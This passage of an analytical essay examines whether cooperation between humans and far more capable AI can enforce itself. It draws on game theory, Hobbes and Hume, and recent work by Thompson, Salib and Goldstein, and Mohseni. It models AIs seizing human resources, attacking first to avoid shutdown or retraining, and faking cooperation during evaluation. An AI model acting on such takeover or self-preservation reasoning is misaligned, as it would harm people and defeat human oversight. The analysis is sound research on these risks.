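# Can cooperation enforce itself when the agents are far more capable than their overseers?

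## Cooperation without an enforcer, and why strength matters

Cooperation is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it up at every point, with no outside enforcer. Sovereign states depend on this when they sign treaties, and so do traders who have no court to turn to. Whether people could depend on it with AI systems is a newer question, and a harder one because the AI may be far more capable than its overseers, the people and institutions meant to check and correct it.

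The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, offers a concrete case. A superintelligence, meaning an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans, has the goal of making paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. Paperclips take zinc, and humans own the zinc. The AI can buy it at the market price, paying in money, effort or computing power, or it can steal it. In Thompson's starting version humans can punish theft with fines, caps on electricity or loss of internet access, and a harsh enough punishment makes buying the better choice. Now take the punishment away. The AI has bought its zinc for years, it has grown able to take the zinc whenever it likes, and its overseers could not stop it. Does it have any reason left to go on paying? (Thompson thinks it may, if it has rivals or is patient enough.)

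### With and without a court

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) stated that a party to such an agreement stops cooperating if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of what it would gain by continuing. In a book chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) explained that, unlike an ordinary contract, a self-enforcing agreement has no third party to decide whether a breach has happened, whether it was wilful, or how much damage it did. The injured side's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the breach. The penalty therefore equals the value of the lost relationship to the party that broke the agreement, and a breach that nobody discovers carries no penalty.

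A court makes breaking an agreement less attractive by awarding damages, which the state can collect. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), doubted that promises were worth much without this. He thought that nothing breaks more easily than a man's word, and that promises bind only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". A few chapters later he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". On this view, people keep agreements with or without an outside enforcer because they fear the consequences of breaking them, and the two kinds of agreement differ in who imposes those consequences.

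A state can enforce cooperation only if it is stronger than whoever it has to compel. Hobbes made this point in another setting when he wrote that the number of people who must band together to be safe depends on the enemy they fear. A court order works against a company because the company cannot defeat the police. It would not work against an AI with overwhelming capability, meaning enough to defeat all other parties combined while losing little itself.

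*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, because many small enforceable bargains would give both sides something to lose from a fight. But Salib and Goldstein do not think a contract could stop humans and AIs from destroying or disempowering each other. It would be too large for any legal process to enforce, and after a breach there would be no one left to sue. Courts can therefore enforce ordinary bargains only while something else keeps the peace, and whatever does so has to be self-enforcing.

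### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually use the prisoner's dilemma to study the temptation to break an agreement. Two parties each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the terms or break them. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the party who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the other party.

| | Other party keeps the terms | Other party breaks the terms |
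|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Break** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other party keeps the terms, a party gets 5 by breaking them and 3 by keeping them. If the other party breaks them, a party gets 1 by breaking them too and 0 by keeping them. Breaking the terms is better in both cases, so both parties break them and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Both parties breaking the terms is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing only its own choice.

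Salib and Goldstein use the same payoffs, multiplied by a thousand, for the relation between humans and AIs under current law. Each side can either "attack" or "ignore" the other. Humans attack by shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an AI attacks by doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order assumes that a successful attack brings gains, that attacks destroy part of what there is to win, that striking is better than having to defend, and that mutual attack destroys the most. These assumptions can be disputed, and Salib and Goldstein themselves mention that the real situation might look more like an assurance game, in which each side would gladly hold back if it were sure the other would too. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

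The usual solution is to repeat the game. Suppose the same two parties meet every period with no known last meeting, and each keeps the terms until the other breaks them, then breaks them for ever. How well this works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one. A patient party has a δ near 1.

A party that keeps the terms for ever gets 3 in each period, which is worth

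3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A party that breaks them gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later period, since the other side will never cooperate again and the best reply to that is to go on breaking. This is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the terms is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

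The numerator is what a party gains today by breaching, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from a successful breach and the payoff under permanent retaliation. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and a breach 9, so by Telser's rule a party that patient keeps the agreement. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7, so the agreement fails.

The threat of retaliation is self-enforcing here. Once each party expects the other to break the terms, neither gains by being the only one to keep them, so retaliating is not against either party's interest. But the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Even two very patient parties can break the terms in every period if each expects the other to do so, and neither could do better by changing only its own behavior.

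Another, less obvious limit is that the calculation assumes the victim of a breach will still be there in the next period and able to retaliate. The victim of a stolen zinc shipment usually can, but in Salib and Goldstein's model each side has reason to make its attack permanent, so that the other cannot regroup and strike back. If such an attack succeeds, there is no next period in which the attacker gets 1 instead of 3.

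A capability gap, which is how far one party exceeds another in planning, speed, knowledge and power to act, could change several of the numbers. The stronger party might gain more from a breach because it can take more, and lose less afterwards if the weaker party can't do much to retaliate. Detection, which is certain in the simple game, might become less likely if the party breaking the terms plans better than the one watching for breaches. Each side earns 3 from cooperation because it needs the other, and the stronger side could outgrow that need. The table doesn't show these effects because it gives both parties the same payoffs. Salib and Goldstein accept that, at the extreme, an arbitrarily powerful AI would lose nothing from conflict and gain nothing from trade, so it would have no reason to cooperate. They also think that extreme is a long way off, and that an AI could be better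 than humans at every task and still gain from trading with them.

### Hobbes and Hume on strength

Two philosophers writing long before game theory disagreed less than one might expect about how strength affects cooperation. Hobbes began from equality. Some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he held that these differences matter little, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in powers of mind, because prudence is only experience, and equal time gives people equal experience of whatever they equally attend to.

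When people are nearly equal, each can hope to win and has reason to strike first, so this equality does not bring peace by itself. But it does give everyone a motive to escape life without a common power. No one is secure there, "how strong or wise soever he be", because even the strongest person is vulnerable while asleep.

Each part of the argument could fail for an AI. A plot works only if the target does not see it coming, and an alliance works only if the allies together are stronger than the target. The remark about prudence fails first because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, even an AI less clever than a human can copy itself at once and work around the clock, so it would gain more experience than a human in the same time. Hobbes does allow for a party that others cannot resist, since one of his two ways to become sovereign is by force, as when a conqueror subdues enemies and lets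 them live on condition that they submit. That is also a kind of peace, but the conquered cannot hold the conqueror to its terms.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered the case of unequal strength in *Of Justice*, a section of the 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". In his view, the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them. They could hold no property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

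The conclusion follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. Rules of property and promise-keeping exist because they are useful, and they lapse where they are not. They would lapse in a world of unlimited plenty, or among people who cared for everyone as much as for themselves, and they do lapse among survivors of a shipwreck. They would also lapse towards the powerless creatures, because the strong suffer no inconvenience from ignoring the rules. Someone who rejects this as an account of what the strong owe to the weak can still take it seriously as a forecast of what the strong have reason to do, and only the forecast matters for whether cooperation can enforce itself.

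Hume was thinking of people as the stronger side. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), the philosopher Marcus Arvan considers what happens if they are not. Arvan takes from Hume and the twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls the idea that justice is realistic only among parties with roughly similar powers, so that none can dominate the rest. Arvan argues that human tyrants tend to fall in the end because no human is vastly superior to all the others. An AI with much greater abilities than humans but a similar psychology, including our temptations, would face no such check. The argument depends on this human-like psychology, because an AI that cared about people for their own sake would not need their power to restrain it.

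Hume's own examples suggest that gentle usage would give little protection. He wrote that Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood to American Indians as men stand to animals, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reaches a similar conclusion from Hume's theory. Humanity in Hume's sense is a fellow-feeling that can extend to any thinking being, but people seldom act on it beyond a narrow circle, and don't do so reliably even within it. For the most part, acting on it is admirable but not required.

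### Three separate questions

Discussions of humans and powerful AI often treat as one question what are really three.

An arrangement is stable if each party, given what it can do and what it expects, prefers to continue it. The condition on δ determines whether this holds for fixed payoffs, but an arrangement that is stable at this year's capabilities may not be stable at next year's. A stable arrangement is also not necessarily a good one, since the "absolute command" and "servile obedience" that Hume described would be very stable.

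Cooperation that holds without an enforcer can still leave the weaker party badly off. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, the weaker party is the AI, and the law forbids humans to delete AIs but lets them keep making AIs work for human ends. The only equilibrium is that humans exploit and AIs obey, with payoffs of 3,500 for the humans and 1,500 for the AIs. Mutual forbearance would have given each side 3,000, but the AIs obey because rebellion would bring them only 1,000. If the roles were reversed, the same payoffs would describe a peaceful world in which people do badly. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a bargain both sides accept can even leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

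Several AIs of similar power might keep the peace with one another because each could hurt the rest, but this gives none of them a reason to spare anyone too weak to hurt them. Hume noticed that a confederacy of the strong can also work against the weak. Men, when united, had the bodily force to keep women in subjection, though Hume thought women could usually break the confederacy. Still, rules can protect people who had no part in making them, such as children, an example the philosopher Annette Baier gives in *Hume on Resentment* (1980). Baier charitably reads Hume as claiming that the powerless cannot depend on such protection. On this reading they might still sometimes get it, but something other than their own strength would have to bring them under the rules.

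Writers have proposed that cooperation across a large capability gap might be sustained by repeated dealing, mutual need, binding promises made before power shifts, punishment by other agents of similar capability, or a distribution of power in which no agent can defeat the rest. Two other proposals rely on the strong agent's own reasoning, which might lead it to restrain itself out of prudence, in case it meets someone stronger still, or for the sake of logical consistency.

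## Repeated dealing: when patience keeps a stronger party from taking everything

Whether the AI in the zinc example has a reason to hold back depends on what people can still do once it stops paying. Thompson starts with people who can punish theft, then removes, one after another, their power to punish, their chance to leave, and the AI's long-term interest in what they make. In every version the AI gives no weight to human welfare, so only its own gains and losses can restrain it.

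### Punishment has to be worth carrying out

In the starting version, the AI moves first, and people then choose whether to answer a theft with a sanction, meaning any loss that one party inflicts on another for breaking the terms. The sanction deters theft only if it is harsh enough and people would find it worth imposing, since they also lose something by punishing. Suppose the theft does people 8 units of harm. If they would lose 5 units by imposing the sanction, they punish, and an AI that foresees this buys the zinc. If they would lose 12, they let the theft pass, and an AI that foresees this steals the zinc.

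Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. But the same reasoning implies that sanctions could fail long before an AI is strong enough to resist them. If an AI runs the power grid, people can still switch it off, but doing so may harm them more than losing the zinc did.

### When people can leave

Suppose next that no human government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. The AI can take whatever it likes from the people near it, but not from its rivals, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The game now repeats forever. Besides buying and stealing, the AI can skim, which means taking some of the zinc without paying but leaving enough that people would rather stay.

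Thompson assumes that people respond to a full seizure by leaving for good. Their threat to leave is credible as long as the rival would take less from them than the local AI does, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is kinder.

Three amounts then decide what the AI does. S is what it gets in the period when it takes everything, T is what it gets in each period by taking part, and s is its income in each period after a seizure. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the AI compares two sums over all periods: T/(1 − δ) for taking part for ever, and S + δs/(1 − δ) for taking everything. It holds back if taking part is worth at least as much, which gives the condition for restraint:

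δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. By taking everything, the AI gains 6 today but loses 3 in every later period, so it holds back if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.8, holding back is worth 20 and taking everything is worth 14. At δ = 0.5, the values are 8 and 11, so the AI takes everything.

| Taking everything (S) | Taking part (T) | Income after a seizure (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI holds back |
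|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | no δ below 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.92 |

When s is 3.9, an AI that seizes everything loses only 0.1 in each later period. Even without discounting, these losses would take sixty periods to add up to the 6 it gained. When s is 4, it loses nothing later, so it has no reason to hold back, however patient it is. Thompson rules this case out by assuming throughout that T is greater than s.

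The AI's ability to replace what people produce raises s. If it can run the mines itself, its income after a seizure no longer depends much on whether people stay and work. It only needs to replace the share it was taking. If people produce 10 units in each period and the AI takes 4, it loses its reason for restraint once it can get 4 without them.

The last row of the table shows a different danger. People own land, machines and savings as well as what they produce in a year, and an AI could seize all of this at once. The AI has to be more patient to hold back when there is more to seize.

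### A ruler whose subjects cannot leave

People may have no alternative to turn to, because the AIs collude or one of them is far stronger than the rest. For this situation Thompson borrows from the economist Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares two kinds of bandit. Roving bandits compete to steal, which destroys people's incentive to invest and produce and leaves little for anyone, including the bandits. A stationary bandit settles down as a dictator, monopolises theft and turns it into taxes. A dictator whose position is secure collects more tax when the population is more productive, and so has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in keeping order and providing other public goods.

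In this version of the model, people have no moves. They produce less after a seizure because they have no incentive to make zinc that the AI will take, or because the seizure destroyed their means of making it. The AI compares the same three amounts as before, with T now standing for a tax, and the condition on δ does not change. Thompson adds that the AI might even limit its own power, for example by capping its share, if people then produced enough extra zinc to offset what it gave up.

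Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it would have no natural lifespan and backups could preserve it indefinitely. On this view, training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire. Other researchers have suggested such training because an AI with a short horizon has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Both could be right, since a short horizon might make an AI less likely to gain control but more destructive if it did.

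An AI with a long lifespan may also have an insecure position. Olson observed that an autocrat who expects a short tenure gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more now than the tax it would yield over that tenure. An AI that expects its overseers to replace it, or a rival to displace it, could be in the same position. If it would discount the next period by only 1 per cent but has a 40 per cent chance of losing control before then, its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, which is below the 0.67 it would need in the first row of the table.

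The formula treats s as fixed, so it leaves out another way patience can work against people. A patient AI has more reason than an impatient one to invest in machines that will one day do people's work. It might tax people lightly until the machines are ready and then seize everything.

Rulers do not always behave as the model predicts. The blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. A paperclip maximiser might fit the assumption better than they did, since everything it wants takes resources. But an AI that saw its subjects as a threat might give up some of their output to make them harmless. The AI in Thompson's model never faces this choice, because the trapped people pose no threat.

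### Is taxation a kind of cooperation?

The AI never trades in either version, whether or not people can leave. Thompson ranks its payoffs S > T > s > E, where E is what it gets by paying for zinc. Taking part of the zinc without paying is always better for the AI than buying it, so a patient AI taxes and an impatient one takes everything. Rivals and patience therefore give it a reason to take less, but not to keep paying.

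When people can leave, this may barely qualify as self-enforcing cooperation. The AI prefers skimming to taking everything, people prefer staying to leaving, and nobody outside has to compel either of them. The term is harder to apply when people are trapped. The AI taxes them every period and gives them nothing in return, and the game includes nothing they could refuse to do. Only the AI is holding back, and it does so for its own reasons. Its restraint could still leave people with a poor life instead of nothing.

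Olson's dictator is a somewhat better partner than Thompson's AI, because subjects at least get order and public goods for their taxes. Thompson thinks the AI might also find it worthwhile to nurture the people it taxes. But any help would have to yield at least as much extra output as it used up, so under this model the AI has reason to help only people who produce something it wants.

### Payment in advance

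In the last version, the AI has no stake in what people produce in the future. It has one opportunity to take from them, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc and none can count on being there later. Thompson builds here on *Trading with Bandits* (2007), in which the economist Leeson studied producers and middlemen in late precolonial west central Africa. *African Political Economy*, another account of this trade, places the producers in the remote interior around the Upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers. The middlemen were usually stronger, there was no formal policing, and the middlemen could generally get goods more easily by violence than by trade.

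The producers found two ways to trade with the middlemen. They demanded tribute from travelling traders to compensate for the risk, and they used credit to change what the middlemen could gain from plunder compared with trade. Thompson's model uses only credit. People first decide whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or just enough for themselves. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI has almost nothing to steal, so it can either ignore them or pay now for zinc they will produce later.

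Suppose that buying zinc is worth 6 to the AI, ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere is worth 3, and stealing the little they have is worth 1. If the AI pays in advance, it has to wait for the zinc, so the deal is worth only 6β, where β is its discount factor over the wait. The AI therefore pays if β is at least 0.5. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence. Once paid, people deliver the zinc, because if they didn't, the AI would take what it could from them to recover the debt.

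The threat to produce little is credible, since nobody gains by making a surplus only to lose it. In this version, the AI does trade. If it is patient enough, people who sell on credit get the full value of the sale, which is the best result the model allows them, while people under a monopolist lose something in every period. These payoffs contradict Thompson's description of people's welfare as getting worse with each version of the model.

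The arrangement works only if the AI cannot take the payment back or people use it up first. A more serious problem is that the example gives the AI no way to force people to work. Suppose it had one, and forced labour were worth F to it after allowing for the wait, the resources spent guarding people, and work done badly or not at all. The AI would then pay in advance only if 6β were at least 3 and at least F. At β = 0.9 the credit deal is worth 5.4, so the AI pays if F is 4 and uses force if F is 5.5.

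Leeson's middlemen had to deal with producers in a remote interior, and a traveling trader cannot stay to supervise people until the goods are ready. A highly capable AI might be able to watch many people at once with little effort, so F would probably rise with its capability. Even an AI with only one opportunity to take from people would have time to put them to work, because it has time to pay them and wait for delivery, and it could use that time to supervise them instead. Thompson does consider enslavement, but as a variation on the monopolist's rule over trapped people, where the AI would weigh the gain from compulsion against the output it lost later.

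Thompson concludes from the whole set of cases that the worst outcome occurs only when all three conditions hold: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. The condition for restraint suggests that this is too hopeful, because once s is as large as T, an AI that nobody can punish takes everything, however patient it is. People who can leave may save some of what they produce later, but they cannot prevent the seizure by threatening to leave.

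### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein hope to make trade attractive by changing the law before any AI is strong enough to tax people instead. In their one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3,000 from peace and 1,000 from mutual attack, while a side that attacks alone gets 5,000.

They argue that AIs have an incentive to attack because the law treats AIs as property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has reason to shut the first one down or retrain it. The company gets all the benefit, but everyone bears the risk that the AI fights back. An AI that expects this has reason to attack first. Threatening it with legal penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

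The example of exploited but obedient AIs showed that forbidding people to delete AIs can be enough to keep the peace, but Salib and Goldstein find that this depends heavily on the exact payoffs. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no protection of this kind can bring peace. Whatever one side gains from these protections, the other loses. For the AI to prefer obeying to attacking, people would have to let it keep more than 1,000, and they would then get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

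Contracts can make both sides better off. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and at a price of 3 each ends up with 3. Without a court this is another prisoner's dilemma, so no sale takes place and each is left with 1. With a court, a party who cheats pays damages and ends up with 2, so both keep to the deal. In the same way, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it wished. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, but Salib and Goldstein think it would probably not need political rights.

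An attack would now end a long series of such deals. To see the effect on the larger game, suppose that peace still brings 3,000 and that trade adds 200 in every period, starting now. Attacking brings 5,000 and ends the trade. Peace is at least as good when

3,000 + 200/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,000,

which requires δ to be at least 0.9. If trade brought 500 in every period, a δ of 0.75 would be enough. If it brought only 20, δ would have to be 0.99. The result depends on how much the stronger side gains from trade, just as restraint in Thompson's model depends on how much the AI would lose if people stopped producing.

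Trade does not remove the fear of being attacked first. A side that expects an immediate attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help, even if it could not compel anyone, by serving as a Schelling point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to do so.

Legal rights would also make punishment useful, because an AI that owns property and has plans of its own can lose them. But an AI could use the same rights to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think this is less dangerous than it might seem, because the rights also give the AI more reason to keep the peace. That is plausible as long as the gains from trade grow at least as fast as the gains from attacking. In the calculation above, the 5,000 stays the same however rich the AI becomes. If trade also helped the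 AI pay for a safer and more profitable attack, that number would rise, and the AI would need more patience to keep the peace.

### How much power the proposal can handle

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three groups by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that people could turn off at once. A moderate-power AI has roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin. It has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but fighting people would be risky for it. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to.

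The proposal is meant for systems of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein expect to be the main kind in the short and medium term. They describe high-power systems, which may need nothing from people, as "too strong to do much about", though a superintelligence that still gained from trade would not count as high-power.

These categories depend on an AI's relation to people as well as on its intelligence. An AI could be far better than its overseers at planning and still depend on them for electricity, chips or repairs, and contracts might then give it a good reason to remain peaceful. Another AI with the same abilities might have no such reason if it had its own power stations and factories. Overseers therefore could not learn which of these situations they were in by testing how well an AI reasons.

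Legal rights would make little difference to the AI that rules over trapped people in Thompson's model, because it can already keep what it takes without a court's protection. Even if people offered it a fair contract, it would get more by taxing them, according to Thompson's ranking of payoffs. The rights need to influence the AI earlier, by making peace worthwhile when it could not yet be sure of winning.

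### Capability does not bring cooperation with it

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue against expecting an AI to get better at cooperating as it gets better at everything else. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers train it as though the world were a fixed source of feedback and other agents were patterns to predict. They describe cooperation as the process by which many parties who respond to one another settle on good equilibria and avoid bad ones. On this account, a single party cannot possess cooperation as a skill, the way it can possess skill at chess or programming.

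In one hypothetical example, competing AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to guarantee its own users a seat. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking and raising prices, and by the end of the evening restaurants that are officially full have empty tables. Every system has done what its designers asked, and making any one of them more capable would not fix the problem and could make it worse.

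With Thompson's numbers, an AI with a δ of 0.8 taxes people lightly when s is 1 and takes everything they have when s is 3.9. Its patience, goals and understanding of other people are the same in both cases, and only its income after a seizure differs.

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough AI could predict how everyone else would respond and plan around their responses. They reply that other agents react to the predictions. In financial markets, for example, traders who discover a pattern tend to remove it by trading on it. Trivedi and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and failed to coordinate. Those experiments are weak evidence about current systems, since newer models may play such games differently.

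Their formal argument is that an AI can undermine itself by exploiting other agents too aggressively. Exploiting a pattern in others' behaviour brings a direct gain, but it also leads them to change that behaviour, and if they respond strongly enough, the AI loses more than it gains. This assumes that their response hurts the AI. An AI with overwhelming capability might not be hurt by anything people did in response, so the argument gives a capable AI a reason for restraint only while others can still hurt it enough to outweigh the gain. The claim that capability alone does not produce cooperation still holds, because an AI that people could not hurt would have even less need to take their responses into account.

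Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition between AI developers favours cooperative systems, because users can abandon the others, but only under certain conditions. The parties have to meet repeatedly, recognise one another, and be able to build reputations and punish cheating before the damage is too great. AIs often fail to meet these conditions, because their dealings can be anonymous and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on repeated dealing, since people cannot refuse to deal again with an AI that cheated them if they don't recognise it.

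An AI's own values still matter. Suppose training made an AI care about people enough that taking everything from them was worth only 3 to it instead of 10, while taxing them was still worth 4. It would then hold back at any δ, because seizure would no longer bring a short-term gain. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that current training can reliably produce such care. Current training rewards good behaviour against a fixed record of human feedback, and a capable model may learn to look cooperative during evaluation and pursue other goals once it is in use.

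## What happens when the stronger party no longer needs the weaker

The AI in Thompson's model stops holding back once it can replace the share it was taking from people. Mohseni starts from a more hopeful arrangement, in which people and an AI bargain over resources and both can benefit. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies have suggested that people and AI could remain in one because each will need the other. Mohseni's model measures how much they would have to need each other for that to happen.

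### What each side gets

The two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. AI makes resources in human hands m times as productive, so people who get a share y have a payoff of 1 − e^(−my). Before AI, people had the whole unit and m was 1, so their baseline payoff, b, was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. With AI, they can reach the same payoff with a smaller share, x = 1/m. If m is 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before.

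The AI gets κ units of whatever its goal is from each unit of resources it keeps, so κ measures its capability. It reaches this rate only if people get at least a minimum share k, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, the rate falls to θκ, where the fraction θ is the AI's independence, the part of its output it could still produce without human cooperation. The AI may also value people's payoff for its own sake. Its alignment α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on that payoff, and 1 − α is the weight on its own goal.

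### A peaceful bargain below the baseline

A party's baseline is what it would have if the other party did not exist. Its disagreement point is what it would get if the other party existed but the two failed to agree. Mohseni uses John Nash's standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, weighted by bargaining power. Neither side accepts less than its disagreement point, but the rule does not guarantee either side its baseline.

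An AI could lower people's disagreement point by fighting them, or just by outbidding them for land and energy. Suppose a breakdown would cost people half of what they had before AI, leaving them with 0.316. Suppose also that m is 10, k is 0.05, and the AI could produce only a fifth of its output alone. Giving people any share between 0.05 and 0.8 would then leave the AI better off than no deal. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them 0.05, which is worth 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.393, to them. They accept because no deal would leave them with less. They end up 38 per cent below where they started, even though nobody has fought or cheated and the AI still depends on them for four-fifths of its output.

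Dependence therefore makes a good bargain possible but not necessarily likely. Bargaining power in this model stands for patience, speed and the ability to commit, and Mohseni assumes that it grows with capability. In a sweep of 16,384 parameter combinations, a bargain that left both sides above their baselines existed in 62 per cent of cases, but an AI with no care for people agreed to one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. In a separate illustration, where m is 3 and the AI's powers grow together, people already fall below their baseline when the AI can produce about a third of its output alone. They might try to lock in better terms early, but that would help only if the AI still had to keep its promise once it was stronger.

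### How much need is enough

Now take an AI that does not care about people at all, so that α is 0. Alone, with all the resources, it produces κθ. If it leaves people a share y that is at least k, it produces κ(1 − y). It prefers the deal when

κ(1 − y) > κθ, or y < 1 − θ.

People come out ahead only if y is more than x. A share that suits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − x,

and k must also be less than 1 − θ. When x is 0.1, exchange fails once independence reaches 0.9. If keeping human labour going takes a fifth of all resources, it fails at 0.8, because a smaller payment would not get the AI anything.

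Capability cancels out of the condition because a more capable AI gains more from human help but also produces more without it, in the same proportion. People are in trouble only if AI also becomes more independent of them as it becomes more capable, which Mohseni assumes rather than derives. AI's dependence on people would end if it could do all human work, or if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. A steady stream of new tasks for people could preserve it. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are.

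The usual economic reply is comparative advantage. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at everything. In one example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment, while a human doctor can produce only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Smith argues that this would still hold if AI became more abundant, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it.

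In Smith's example, the AI and the doctor together produce $2,200, and the AI alone would produce $2,000, so the AI's independence is about 0.91. Under Mohseni's condition, if people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as before, no acceptable deal gives them that much, even though comparative advantage works exactly as Smith describes. If the doctor's hour had been worth $500, independence would have been 0.8 and such a deal would have existed. Comparative advantage guarantees that people add something, but not that they add enough to cover what they need. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that the principle doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

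Smith's argument is more qualified than the headline suggests, because it requires some limit on AI that does not also bind people, such as a shortage of computing power. If anyone could turn more energy into more computing, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith reposted the piece two years later with the comment that it could be read as a case for legal limits on data centres' use of energy and land. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and lists the end of that arrangement as a worry.

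Rivalry among AIs does not remove the limit either. If several AIs bid for the chance to work with people, they raise people's share until the winner does no better than it would alone, which happens at 1 − θ. At an independence (θ) of 0.95, people get at most 0.05, half of what they need when x is 0.1. Competition lets people collect the whole value of their help, but that value falls to zero as the AIs learn to do without it. AIs that are copies of one model may not compete at all.

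The economist Garett Jones cites today's trade between the powerful and the powerless as evidence that a superintelligence would trade with humans. *AGI and war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that people are currently the most valuable part of an economy, contributing more to production than land or machines, so a conqueror who killed them would destroy most of what there was to win. That reason for restraint weakens as machines take over production.

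### Horses, mitochondria and clover

American farms have already replaced one kind of partner, horses and mules, with tractors. The number of these animals on farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. The animals lasted longest in parts of the South where plots of cotton and tobacco were too small to justify the cost of a tractor, so they kept something like a comparative advantage there. Even so, about two-thirds of the farms that still used them in 1956 did so for fewer than ten days that year, and nearly half of the animals that left farms became pet food.

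Horses then made a partial recovery. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, describes a steady rise from a low point in the 1950s and cites a survey that found 9.2 million horses in 2003. A later survey, reported in EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*, found 6.7 million. In the recovery, people kept horses mostly for companionship and recreation. In the model's terms, care had replaced exchange, and the number of horses depended on how many their owners wanted. The comparison with people is imperfect, because horses owned nothing and could not stop the sale of tractors.

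Mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. The two partners are very unequal but have stayed together. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, explain that between 1,000 and 3,000 bacterial genes disappeared or moved to the host's genome. In some species that live with little oxygen, mitochondria have shrunk to remnants that supply no energy. The cells keep them because they still do some other essential job, most often assembling the iron-sulphur clusters that certain proteins need.

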